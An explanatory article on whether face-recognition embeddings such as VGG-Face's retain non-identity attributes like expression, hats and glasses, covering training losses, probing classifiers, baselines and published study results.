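# What face-recognition networks such as VGG-Face encode besides identity

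## What is a face-recognition network, and why expect its output to hold only identity?

A face-recognition network is a neural network that turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a computer can judge whether two pictures show the same person. Border agencies and phone makers use embeddings to check who someone is. Psychologists and neuroscientists also use them as ready-made measurements of faces.

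A photograph of a face records who the person is, but also details such as a smile, the angle of the head, a hat and the light in the room. A non-identity attribute is anything about a picture that can change while the person stays the same. Engineers train face-recognition networks on identity alone, so it seems reasonable to expect the embedding to leave such attributes out. Researchers rely on that expectation when they treat an embedding as a description of the face itself. Many of them have used VGG-Face, which a group at the University of Oxford released in 2015 and which has not changed since.

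### From photograph to decision

*DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014), a paper on Facebook's recogniser, describes the conventional face-recognition pipeline as four stages: detect, align, represent and classify. A detector finds the face in a photo and draws a box around it. Software then cuts the face out and usually shifts, scales or rotates it so that the eyes and mouth land in standard positions. The network receives only this cut-out image, called the crop.

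The way an image is cropped affects how much hair, clothing and background reach the network, and papers crop differently. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) cropped tightly around the face and adjusted only position and scale. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) aligned faces using five facial points and cropped them to 112 by 112 pixels. *VGGFace2* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2017) enlarged the face detector's bounding box by a factor of 0.3 to include the whole head.

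The network converts the crop into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (128 for FaceNet, 512 for ArcFace and usually 4,096 for VGG-Face). Nobody assigns individual numbers a meaning such as "width of nose". Training determines them all together, and recognition uses only how close two lists are to each other. An embedding stored to recognise someone later is called a template.

Now a second photograph arrives, perhaps from a passport, and gets an embedding of its own. Software commonly scales both lists to length 1 and compares them by squared distance or by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For lists of length 1 the two measures carry the same information, because

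$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta .$$

The system declares a match if the two embeddings are close enough. Schroff and colleagues illustrated this with pairs of pictures that differed in pose and lighting. On their scale, where 0 means identical and 4 means opposite, a threshold of 1.1 classified every pair correctly. That corresponds to a cosine of 0.45, or an angle of about 63 degrees between the embeddings.

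In real systems, operators set the threshold according to the errors they will tolerate. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A false match occurs when pictures of two different people score at or above the threshold, and a false non-match when two pictures of one person score below it. The operator chooses a false match rate, then uses the scores of pairs known to show different people to find the threshold that gives that rate. The US standards institute NIST uses a rate of one in a million for its visa and border tests. At that rate, with ten million pairs of different people, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Systems also use the same embeddings to search a database for the nearest template.

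### VGG-Face and its namesake

In *Deep Face Recognition*, Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman assembled 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 people, with human annotators checking part of the work. They trained a network to name the person in each picture. The network scored 98.95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test of telling whether two pictures show the same person. FaceNet had reached 99.63% with 200 million training pictures.

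The input to VGG-Face is a colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. It first passes through thirteen convolutional layers, arranged in five groups. Each layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. After each group, a pooling step halves the width and height, which leaves a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers in each cell after the last group. Three fully connected layers follow, called fc6, fc7 and fc8, in which every output depends on every input. The first two produce 4,096 numbers each, and fc8 produces 2,622 scores, one for each person in the training set.

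Those final scores are of little use for anyone outside the training set, so researchers usually drop fc8 and keep the 4,096 numbers from fc7. *VGG16*, a documentation page from the Swiss research institute Idiap, prescribes using the fc7 output as the template and comparing it with others by cosine similarity. In *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Reveals the Mechanism*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021) tested how well those numbers identify new people. They froze everything up to fc7, replaced fc8 with a new layer for 300 people from outside the original training set, and trained only that layer. The retrained network named the right person 77.6% of the time, compared with 0.33% for guessing. The same group sorted the 2,271 training identities that were still downloadable and classed 87% of them as white, so the network had much less training in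 telling apart people who weren't white.

VGGFace2 is easy to confuse with VGG-Face. It is a later dataset from the same Oxford group, with 3.31 million pictures of 9,131 people, but people also use the name for networks trained on it. Those networks have a different architecture (ResNet-50 or a close relative) and output 2,048 numbers. Cao and colleagues used VGG-Face to filter wrongly labelled pictures out of the dataset, then trained new networks on it. In a test on 500 held-out people, a ResNet-50 trained on the older VGG-Face pictures misidentified 10.6% of faces, compared with 3.9% for the same design trained on VGGFace2. A measurement on one of these networks therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

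### Three training objectives

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. Three losses were used to train most of the networks relevant here.

**Softmax classification** is how VGG-Face learned. Write $x$ for the embedding of a picture of person $y$. The final layer holds a list of weights $W_j$ and an offset $b_j$ for each of the $n$ people in the training set, and the loss is

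$$L = -\log \frac{e^{W_y\cdot x+b_y}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{W_j\cdot x+b_j}} .$$

The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the right person. With only two people and scores of 5 for the right one and 2 for the other, that probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 3.05. Training lowers the loss by moving $x$ towards $W_y$ and away from the other people's weights. Since all pictures of one person share the same $W_y$, their $x$ vectors gather together, while those of other people gather elsewhere.

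**The triplet loss** does without a list of people. Schroff and colleagues took three pictures at a time: an anchor $a$, another picture $p$ of the same person, and a picture $n$ of someone else. With $f$ for the network, the loss is

$$L = \max\left(0,\ \|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 - \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2 + \alpha\right).$$

The stranger's squared distance from the anchor must exceed the matching picture's by at least the margin $\alpha$, which the Google team set to 0.2. If the matching picture is at a squared distance of 0.5 and the stranger is at 0.6, the loss is 0.1, and training pulls the matching pair together and pushes the stranger away. Once the stranger is at 0.9, the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the network. Most random triplets reach zero loss early in training, so the team searched each batch for strangers who were still too close to the anchor.

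**The angular margin** of ArcFace is a stricter version of softmax. Deng and colleagues objected that plain softmax separates the people in the training set without explicitly making each person's pictures cluster tightly, which hurts when a system has to compare strangers under large changes of pose or age. They scaled embeddings and weights to a fixed length, so that a score depends only on the angle $\theta_j$ between the embedding and person $j$'s weights, which act as a centre for that person. Then they added a penalty $m$ to the angle for the correct person:

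$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}} .$$

Here $s$ is a scaling constant of 64 and $m$ is 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. During training, a picture 30 degrees from its own person's centre is treated as if it were 59 degrees away. Another person's centre 50 degrees away then counts as closer, even though the picture is actually nearer to its own. The loss stays high until the picture moves closer to its own centre or the other centre moves farther away.

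All three formulas reward placing pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart. The only label they use is the person's identity, and none has a term for a smile or a hat.

### Networks in use in 2026

Nearly every modern recogniser still maps an aligned crop to a fixed-length embedding, according to Hurtik and Sochor (2026) in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*. They call ArcFace the de facto open baseline and tested it alongside three newer models, LVFace, TopoFR and EdgeFace. EdgeFace is small enough for phones. *LBFTI* (2026), a study of rebuilding faces from templates, lists seven margin-based methods as the mainstream: ArcFace, FaceNet, ElasticFace, MagFace, AdaFace, SphereFace and CurricularFace.

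The architecture and scale of face-recognition networks have changed more than their training objectives. *LVFace* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that convolutional networks still dominated the field. It introduces a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. The model ranked first in an ongoing competition on masked faces in March 2025, but it still trains with a margin loss. Dai and colleagues trained their transformers on WebFace42M, which has 42 million pictures of about two million people, some sixteen times as many pictures as VGG-Face was trained on.

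VGG-Face is old by those standards, but people still use it. It is the default model in DeepFace, a popular Python package that also offers FaceNet and ArcFace and shares its name with Facebook's 2014 system. Neuroscientists use VGG-Face as a stand-in for human face processing. *Prediction error processing and sharpening of expected information across the face-processing hierarchy* (Garlichs and Blank, 2024) compared brain scans of 43 people with activity in two of VGG-Face's pooling layers, but not in fc7.

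### What the embedding is supposed to leave out

The pictures of one person in a training set differ in expression, pose, lighting, hairstyle and setting. A network lowers its loss by giving them all similar embeddings, so one might expect training to discard whatever varies between pictures of the same person and keep what stays constant. An embedding that barely changes when an attribute changes is called invariant to that attribute.

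The people who build and study these networks have described the goal this way. Schroff and colleagues wanted small distances between pictures of one person "independent of imaging conditions". Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) write in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* that in theory the embedding should depend only on identity. If this held perfectly, all pictures of a person would map to a single point. Oxford University Innovation's licensing page, *VGG-Face*, calls the network's output a "vector coding of a person's identity". Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford relied on the same expectation when they used VGG-Face scores to measure facial structure, meaning the lasting shape of the face, including the nose and jaw.

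Recognition only requires the distance between two pictures to be below a threshold if they show the same person and above it if they don't. With FaceNet's illustrative threshold of 1.1, a smiling profile and a solemn frontal view of the same woman could be 0.8 apart and the system would still match them correctly. Leroy and colleagues make the general point that the arrangement of pictures within one person's region is not crucial for performance, as long as each picture lands in the right region and no one else's pictures land there.

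The FaceNet paper counts this looseness as an advantage. Schroff and colleagues preferred the triplet loss to an earlier loss on pairs of pictures because, in their view, the earlier loss pushed all of a person's faces towards a single point. The triplet loss allowed the faces to "live on a manifold", a continuous surface inside the space of embeddings. Different positions on this surface could correspond to different head angles, for example, without making recognition worse. So the strong expectation does not follow from the objective, since a network can separate people well and still keep information other than identity.

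Leroy and colleagues computed average distances on LFW for several networks. For an ArcFace network, the average was 0.290 between pictures of the same person and 0.996 between pictures of different people, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. For FaceNet, on a different scale, the averages were 0.670 and 1.376. Both networks separate people well on average, but neither comes close to mapping all of a person's pictures to one point. The averages don't show whether the remaining spread is noise or follows something recognisable, such as a smile.

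To test whether a network's output holds more than identity, researchers need pictures of faces whose other attributes are already known. CelebA provides 202,599 pictures of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". The Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces (KDEF) is a laboratory dataset of actors posing seven expressions, photographed from five angles.

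## How do researchers find out what an embedding contains?

Information about a smile may be spread across many of the 4,096 numbers in a VGG-Face embedding, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from all of them whether the face is smiling. They then check how often the probe is right. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they measure a network without changing it.

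### Training a probe

To test VGG-Face for smiles, researchers first freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change. They run labelled pictures through it, store each embedding with its label, and set some of these pairs aside for a final test. On the remaining pairs they train the probe. The simplest kind computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}} ,$$

where $x$ is the embedding, $w$ is a list of 4,096 weights, $b$ is an offset and $p$ is the probability that the person is smiling. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for smiling faces and low for the rest. The researchers then apply the probe to the pairs they set aside. If it beats a suitable baseline there, the attribute is decodable from the embedding. For attributes that come in degrees, such as the angle of the head, they use a regression that predicts a number.

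A probe's score on its own training pictures doesn't show what the embedding contains. With 4,096 weights and an offset, a linear probe can reproduce almost any yes-or-no labelling of up to 4,097 pictures, even if the labels were chosen by tossing a coin. A probe trained on coin-toss labels would be right only about 50% of the time on new pictures.

In *Self-supervised learning of a facial attribute embedding from video*, Wiles, Koepke and Zisserman (2018) trained linear probes on the fc7 outputs of a frozen VGG-Face network to predict expression, head angle and the positions of points on the face. They were mainly studying a different network, which learned from video without labels, and used VGG-Face as a comparison.

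### Linear and multilayer probes

The probe above is linear, meaning it multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It can succeed only if smiling and unsmiling faces lie mostly on opposite sides of a flat boundary in the space of embeddings. A good score shows that the information is present and easy to extract, so another simple classifier could use it too. A multilayer probe passes the numbers through intermediate layers and can draw a curved boundary. Its success shows that the information is present in some form, perhaps one that a simple classifier would miss.

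Alain and Bengio explained why the form of the information matters. Each layer of a network computes its output from the layer before, so no layer can add information about the picture that earlier layers lacked. When they probed ResNet-50, a network trained to name objects, the error of their linear probes fell from 94% near the start to 31% near the end. The error fell because the later layers put information already present in the earlier ones into a form that a linear classifier could use.

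Researchers disagree about how flexible a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, warned that if a network's output keeps all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, so the score reflects the probe's own abilities. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, favored more flexible probes because they wanted to estimate how much information the output contains, which a weak probe underestimates.

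In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a measure that accounts for both a probe's accuracy and its complexity. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. Sending a thousand evenly split smile labels directly takes 1,000 bits. If a simple probe predicts nearly all of them, the sender can transmit the probe and a few corrections in far fewer bits. A complicated probe with the same accuracy takes more bits to describe.

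The right probe for a face embedding depends on the question. The strongest probe available is best for testing whether a thief could extract private details from stolen templates, while a linear probe is better for testing whether a simple regression on VGG-Face scores could have picked up smiles. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) tried multilayer probes of many depths and widths on FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings. Accuracy for each attribute mostly varied by only 1–2%, but they did not report a purely linear probe for comparison.

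### What does a score have to beat?

About 97% of the pictures in one CelebA test set show no hat, so a program that always answers "no hat" is right 97% of the time. This is the majority-class baseline, and a probe's accuracy is informative only if it is higher. Balanced accuracy corrects for the imbalance by averaging the share of pictures with hats that the probe gets right and the share of pictures without hats that it gets right, so always answering "no hat" scores 50%. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random picture with the attribute above a random picture without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

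A classifier can beat chance without showing where its information came from. Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, ran several controls side by side. They trained a small network to recognise 1,503 celebrities, froze it, and trained a linear layer to tell apart the seven expressions in KDEF. They trained the layer on two camera angles and tested it on a third. It identified the right expression 44.4% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

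The same layer scored 20.4% on raw pixels, so it could not easily identify the expressions from the image alone. It scored 16.5% on a network of the same design with random, untrained weights, so the design alone did not explain the result either. But it scored 33.0% on a network trained to classify pictures of land, with no faces in its training data. That network's gain over guessing was about three fifths of the identity network's. Much of the probe's performance therefore came from general visual processing, and training on faces added the rest.

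Linear probes on untrained networks often do better than chance. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used images of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained network identified each letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that in networks with random weights, about 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer respond more strongly to faces than to other things.

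*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which this control overturned an apparent finding. Probes were trained to tell positive from negative film reviews using the internal numbers of BERT, a language model. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The paper's title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

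Such a result rules out the claim that training created the information. It doesn't show that the information is missing, since a random network can pass on much of what was in its input. If VGG-Face scores contain information about smiles, that is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to measure facial structure, whether or not the information came from training.

Researchers also compare probes with a classifier trained directly on the pictures, to learn how much information the embedding has lost. Wiles and colleagues trained a network from scratch on pictures labelled with facial muscle movements, and it reached an average AUC of 0.860. Their linear probe on VGG-Face reached 0.849, so the embedding had lost little of the information that the network trained from scratch could use.

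*Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) makes a similar comparison with newer networks. Without using attribute labels, the researchers fitted one linear transformation from face embeddings to the embeddings of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. This let them search the face embeddings with phrases such as "a person wearing eyeglasses". On a scale where 1 means that every matching face ranks above all the others, their best face network scored 0.542 on CelebA. CLIP scored 0.555 when applied directly to the pictures, and a random transformation scored 0.202. With a related model, MetaCLIP, the face embeddings scored 0.542, higher than the 0.511 that MetaCLIP scored on the pictures themselves. An embedding can't contain more information about a picture than the picture does, so a "ceiling" measured from the pictures is only the score of one particular classifier.

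### New pictures of familiar people

CelebA has about 20 pictures per person. If researchers divide the pictures at random, most people in the test set will also appear in the training set, so a probe can use identity to predict other attributes. For example, an actor might have a beard in 18 of his 20 pictures. His embeddings lie close together because the network was trained to group pictures of the same person. A probe can learn that embeddings in this region are usually labeled "beard" and predict a beard in every new picture of him. It will be right 90% of the time even if the embedding contains no information about whether he has a beard in that particular picture.

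The remedy is to put all of a person's pictures in either the training data or the test data. Terhörst and colleagues did this, training on 70% of the data and testing on the rest. Rubab and colleagues did the same for CelebA, with 6,556 people for training and 2,810 others for testing.

Hewitt and Liang measured the same kind of shortcut in language models. A probe meant to detect whether a word is a noun or a verb in its sentence can do well by memorising what each word usually is. They therefore built a control task in which every word gets a random tag that it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can solve the task only by memorising the words. A multilayer probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control. A linear probe was almost as accurate on the real task, at 97.2%, but much worse at memorising, with 71.2% on the control. The gap between a probe's two scores, which they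 call selectivity, was 4.5 points for the multilayer probe and 26.0 for the linear one.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that random tags create an artificial task that bears little resemblance to real language, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a check on probes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, found it less clear how to build control tasks for anything other than single words. Faces offer a natural equivalent in which each person, rather than each word, gets a random yes or no that applies to all of their pictures. If a probe can predict those answers for new pictures of the same people, it is recognising the people, and it will do no better than chance on people who weren't in its training data.

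The shortcut inflates some scores more than others. Rubab and colleagues also used UTKFace, a dataset that doesn't record who is in each picture, so they had to split it by picture. As a check, they grouped similar faces, kept each group on one side of the split and repeated the test. Scores changed by at most 0.03. But their searches of that dataset covered only age, sex and ethnicity, so the check provides little evidence about beards or smiles.

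A probe tested on new people can still rely on shortcuts. Terhörst and colleagues found strong correlations among CelebA's labels, such as lipstick with women and beards with men, so a probe for lipstick can score well on new people by detecting their sex. Comparing pictures of the same person with and without lipstick would avoid this. KDEF has this kind of balance because each of its 70 actors poses all seven expressions, so knowing the actor gives no clue to the expression. However, Schwartz and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same actors, so it may have learned how these particular people look when angry and might do worse on others.

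### Smiles, hats and glasses in two embeddings

Li, Smith and Huber (2023), in *ID2image*, tested how well probes could recover three attributes from embeddings of CelebA pictures. The embeddings came from a network trained on VGGFace2 and an ArcFace network. For each attribute, they trained a separate three-layer probe on about 188,000 pictures and tested it on 15,000. They also predicted the positions of facial points and the picture's colours, and tried to reconstruct the picture itself.

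Raw accuracy makes their results hard to compare, because the baselines differ so much. A better guide is the share of the baseline's errors that the probe removes:

$$\text{error removed} = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{100\% - \text{baseline}} .$$

For smiling, the baseline is wrong 49.6% of the time and the VGGFace2 probe is wrong 9.0% of the time, so the probe's error rate is about 82% lower.

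| Attribute | Baseline | VGGFace2 accuracy | Error removed | ArcFace accuracy | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 50.4% | 91.0% | 82% | 81.7% | 63% |
| Wearing a hat | 96.7% | 99.0% | 70% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Eyeglasses | 94.0% | 99.7% | 95% | 96.7% | 45% |

Raw accuracy can be a misleading measure of what an embedding contains. Probes on ArcFace embeddings were 96.7% accurate for both hats and glasses and 81.7% accurate for smiles. But the hat probe did no better than always answering "no hat", while the smile probe made 63% fewer errors than always giving the more common answer. Probes on the VGGFace2 embedding were more accurate than those on ArcFace for all three attributes. Their scores were also close to those of an older classifier that used the images themselves, for which Li and colleagues quote accuracies of 92% for smiling and 99% for both hats and glasses.

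ArcFace embeddings do retain information about hats. Terhörst and colleagues also tested ArcFace embeddings of CelebA pictures and reported a balanced accuracy of 92.8% for hats. If their probe was equally accurate on pictures with and without hats, then in 1,000 pictures, 33 of which show a hat, it would find about 31 of the hats and raise about 70 false alarms. Its raw accuracy would be 92.8%, below the 96.7% it would get by never reporting a hat, so a probe judged on raw accuracy gains little by detecting something so rare.

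Terhörst and colleagues point out that a probe's failure to find information in an embedding does not prove that the information is absent. The pattern may be too complex for the probe, or the probe may have been trained on too few examples or on examples that were too similar.

Some of the accuracy in the table could also come from recognising celebrities who often smile or always wear glasses. Li and colleagues give the number of pictures in each set but don't say whether the same people appear in more than one. Terhörst and colleagues got 71.7% for smiling with ArcFace on people absent from training, 10 points below Li and colleagues' result. The choice of measure doesn't explain the gap, because smiling is so evenly split in CelebA that balanced and raw accuracy are nearly the same. The gap could come from familiar faces, or from differences between the two ArcFace networks, the crops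 or the probes.

Whatever the answer, smiles can be decoded from these embeddings, although the exact figures in the table may be too high. Terhörst and colleagues' 71.7% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, and their probe on FaceNet embeddings reached 80.1%, also on new people.

### Available information and used information

A successful probe shows that information is available in an embedding, but not that the recogniser uses it to match faces. A probe learns its own weights, while a recogniser compares whole embeddings, so information that a probe can extract may have little effect on matching.

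A linear probe can reliably detect an attribute that has little effect on matching. In embeddings of length 1, for example, smiling faces might sit at about +0.05 along some direction and unsmiling ones at about −0.05. If the two groups hardly overlap, a linear probe will classify almost every face correctly, because training can give that direction as much weight as it needs. But if a smiling and an unsmiling picture of the same woman are at a squared distance of 0.6, the smile contributes 0.1², or 0.01, which is less than 2% of the total and would rarely change a match. This is why some researchers, including Leroy and colleagues, study how attributes relate to the distances themselves.

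A more direct test is to remove the information and measure how the model's performance changes. Belinkov describes how Yanai Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe on a language model to detect a property such as part of speech, deleted the direction that the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. They then checked how well the model still predicted words. Removing a property that was easy to probe did not always affect the model much. By contrast, in an earlier experiment, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's internal numbers, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. So models use some of the information that probes can decode but not all of it, and a probe's score is not enough to determine which information is used.

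Similar experiments exist for images. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* examined a network with the same VGG-16 design as VGG-Face, trained only to name objects, and found units that responded selectively to emotional pictures. Amplifying those units improved emotion recognition more than amplifying random ones, evidence that they contribute to that task. For face recognition, *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) reports that training a network to unlearn non-identity attributes made it better at verifying faces. This suggests that those attributes had been interfering with recognition, but the evidence is indirect because the extra training changes the whole network, not only the attributes.

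A probe can show that an embedding contains certain information, but not whether a classifier built on the embedding uses it. Suppose a psychologist trains a classifier to predict extraversion from VGG-Face embeddings, and a probe shows that the embeddings also contain information about smiling. The classifier may be relying on smiles or on something else. The psychologist could test it on pictures in which everyone has a neutral expression, or remove the directions that encode smiling and retrain it. If accuracy fell sharply in the first test, smiles would be a likely reason. The second test is harder to interpret because, if women smile more than men in the pictures, removing those directions will also remove some information about sex.

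## Do networks trained on identity retain facial expression?

Networks trained only to recognise people, including VGG-Face, retain information about facial expression. A linear probe can distinguish happy faces from angry or frightened ones, even for people absent from the probe's training data. However, changing the expression usually moves an embedding less than changing the person or turning the head a long way, so methods that only compare which pictures lie close together can miss expression.

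### Expressions on unfamiliar faces

Colón, Castillo and O'Toole (2021), in *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*, studied a ResNet-101 face recogniser trained on 5.7 million pictures. They gave it 4,060 KDEF pictures of 58 actors. Each actor had posed every expression twice, with views from the front, 45 degrees to each side and both full profiles. The network turned each picture into a 512-number embedding.

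Their probe used linear discriminant analysis, which treats the embeddings of each expression as a cloud of points and assumes that all the clouds have the same shape. When the expressions are equally common, it assigns a new embedding $x$ to the expression $k$ with the highest score

$$s_k(x) = \mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average embedding for that expression, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely embeddings scatter around their expression's average in each direction. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives little weight to directions in which faces with the same expression vary a lot, for instance because they belong to different people.

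For each test, the researchers trained the probe on 798 pictures of 57 actors, all seen from one angle. They then tested it on pictures of the remaining actor from the other angles, and repeated this for every actor and every angle. The probe therefore could not benefit from familiar faces or a person's sex.

The probe identified happy faces most accurately (76.8%), followed by surprised, disgusted, angry, neutral, sad and fearful ones. Its 42.0% accuracy on fearful faces was still well above the 14.3% expected from guessing. Accuracy was about the same from every angle. People also tend to find happiness easiest to recognise, and often find fear hardest. Colón and colleagues did not run the same probe on an untrained network, so it is unclear from their scores whether the expression information came from identity training.

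The researchers also compared each actor's 70 pictures with one another by cosine similarity. Whatever the expression, pictures from the front and from 45 degrees were similar to each other, while full profiles differed from both. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the pictures grouped first by person, then by head angle, and only loosely by expression.

### From layer to layer

Schwartz and colleagues tested whether a network trained on identity loses expression information gradually from layer to layer. They attached linear probes at four depths of their CelebA identity network: after the first convolutional layer and after each of three blocks of layers. They also probed a network of the same design trained on 28,709 pictures labelled by expression, the network trained on pictures of land, and an untrained network. They built ten copies of each network from different random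 starting weights and averaged the results. They again tested the probes on a new camera angle in KDEF.

| Network trained on | Probe predicts | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Expression | 17.6% | 16.7% | 23.0% | 44.4% |
| Expression | Expression | 17.2% | 17.3% | 24.9% | 53.4% |
| Land | Expression | 15.9% | 16.0% | 23.5% | 33.0% |
| Nothing | Expression | 16.5% | 16.2% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
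| Identity | Identity | 9.6% | 11.9% | 22.7% | 53.8% |
| Expression | Identity | 9.6% | 6.3% | 14.8% | 20.2% |
| Land | Identity | 9.5% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 29.6% |
| Nothing | Identity | 7.9% | 7.1% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

Chance accuracy is 14.3% for expression and 1.4% for identity. In the identity network, expression could be decoded more accurately from deeper layers, and most of the improvement came in the last block, as it did for identity. By the end, the identity network's gain over chance on expression was about three quarters of the expression network's. Up to the second block, the land network did as well as the identity network, so the benefit of training on faces appeared only at the end.

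The evidence that networks trained on expression retain identity is weaker. A probe on the expression network identified the right one of 70 actors 20.2% of the time, well above guessing and above the 6.3% for a probe on raw pixels. But the land network, which was trained on only 2,100 pictures and no faces, reached 29.6%. Schwartz and colleagues had proposed that learning to separate identity from expression helps with both tasks. Their results fit that idea for identity training, which beat land training at expression by 11 points, but expression training did worse than land training at identity.

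The team also asked whether identity and expression depend on the same features. For each layer, they averaged every actor's responses over all expressions and found the five directions along which actors differed most. They then averaged over actors and found five directions for expression. With $\theta_{ij}$ for the angle between identity direction $i$ and expression direction $j$, the overlap is

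$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\cos^2\theta_{ij} .$$

The overlap between the two sets of directions is 5 if they span the same space and 0 if every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other. It shrank from layer to layer in the identity network, so the features that separated people became more distinct from those that separated expressions.

Some of that decline may have little to do with faces. Two random sets of five directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have an average overlap of $25/d$, so the measure falls if later layers have more dimensions. The land network is a fairer comparison because it has the same layers. Its overlap also fell with depth but stayed higher than in the networks trained on faces, which suggests that face training added to the separation.

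These results come from a weak recogniser. It used grey 48-by-48-pixel pictures and named the right celebrity in only 26.5% of new pictures, though guessing among the 1,503 people would be right less than 0.1% of the time. Leroy and colleagues hypothesise that invariance across pictures of the same person is a sign of good recognition, so a better recogniser might discard more information about expression. Colón and colleagues' network was far better at recognition and still retained expression. However, their test was harder in one respect because it used unfamiliar people, so comparing the two studies' scores can't show whether retention falls as recognition improves.

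### VGG-Face's 4,096 numbers

Wiles and colleagues tested their linear probe of VGG-Face on eight expressions in AffectNet, a large collection of web photographs. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on their own video network and on an autoencoder, which learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUCs).

| Expression | VGG-Face | Video network | Autoencoder |
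|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.922 | 0.904 | 0.800 |
| Fear | 0.823 | 0.778 | 0.706 |
| Surprise | 0.814 | 0.786 | 0.661 |
| Disgust | 0.814 | 0.725 | 0.634 |
| Anger | 0.812 | 0.764 | 0.683 |
| Sad | 0.805 | 0.709 | 0.647 |
| Contempt | 0.771 | 0.722 | 0.650 |
| Neutral | 0.759 | 0.723 | 0.658 |
| Average | 0.815 | 0.764 | 0.680 |

VGG-Face did better on every expression than a network designed to capture expression and head angle. VGG-Face's average was close to the 0.82 that Wiles and colleagues quote for AlexNet, an older network trained with expression labels.

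Fear comes second here but came last in Colón and colleagues' test, partly because the two tests use different measures. The AUC for fear depends only on how often frightened faces get higher fear scores than other faces. In a seven-way choice, a frightened face counts as an error if the probe gives surprise even a slightly higher probability than fear.

The same team tested VGG-Face on 11 individual facial movements in EmotioNet, another collection of web photographs. VGG-Face scored 0.957 on pulling up the corners of the mouth, the main movement in a smile, close to the 0.975 of a network trained from scratch on labels for these movements. It did worse than that network on parted lips (0.865 against 0.964) and a dropped jaw (0.730 against 0.815), but better on raised inner eyebrows (0.818 against 0.747). So the embedding seems to have lost more information about whether the mouth is open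 than about whether the person is smiling.

These web photographs lack KDEF's balance, so shortcuts such as detecting a person's sex may have raised the scores.

### Expression-selective units in VGG-Face

In *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested VGG-Face on balanced, posed pictures with the backgrounds removed and brightness and contrast matched. They studied the last convolutional layer rather than fc7, so their experiment shows what information reaches the final stages of the network, while the experiment by Wiles and colleagues shows what comes out of those stages.

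The layer has 100,352 units, each producing one number. The researchers presented 624 pictures of 104 people with six expressions and looked for units whose responses varied with expression but not with the person. They found 1,259 in VGG-Face, 835 in a network of the same design trained to name objects, and 644 in an untrained version.

These counts are weak evidence on their own. The researchers counted a unit as responsive to expression if its response had at most a 1% probability of arising by chance. Even if no unit in the layer responded to expression, about 1,000 would pass that test by chance.

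A classifier trained on VGG-Face's selected units identified 76.8% of expressions in the original pictures, where guessing gives 16.7%. That figure is probably too high, because the team selected the units using the same people it tested them on. A more informative test used 402 pictures of 67 people who were not in the data used to select the units or train the classifier. The classifier identified 67.9% of those expressions, compared with 73.5% for 20 students who saw the same pictures.

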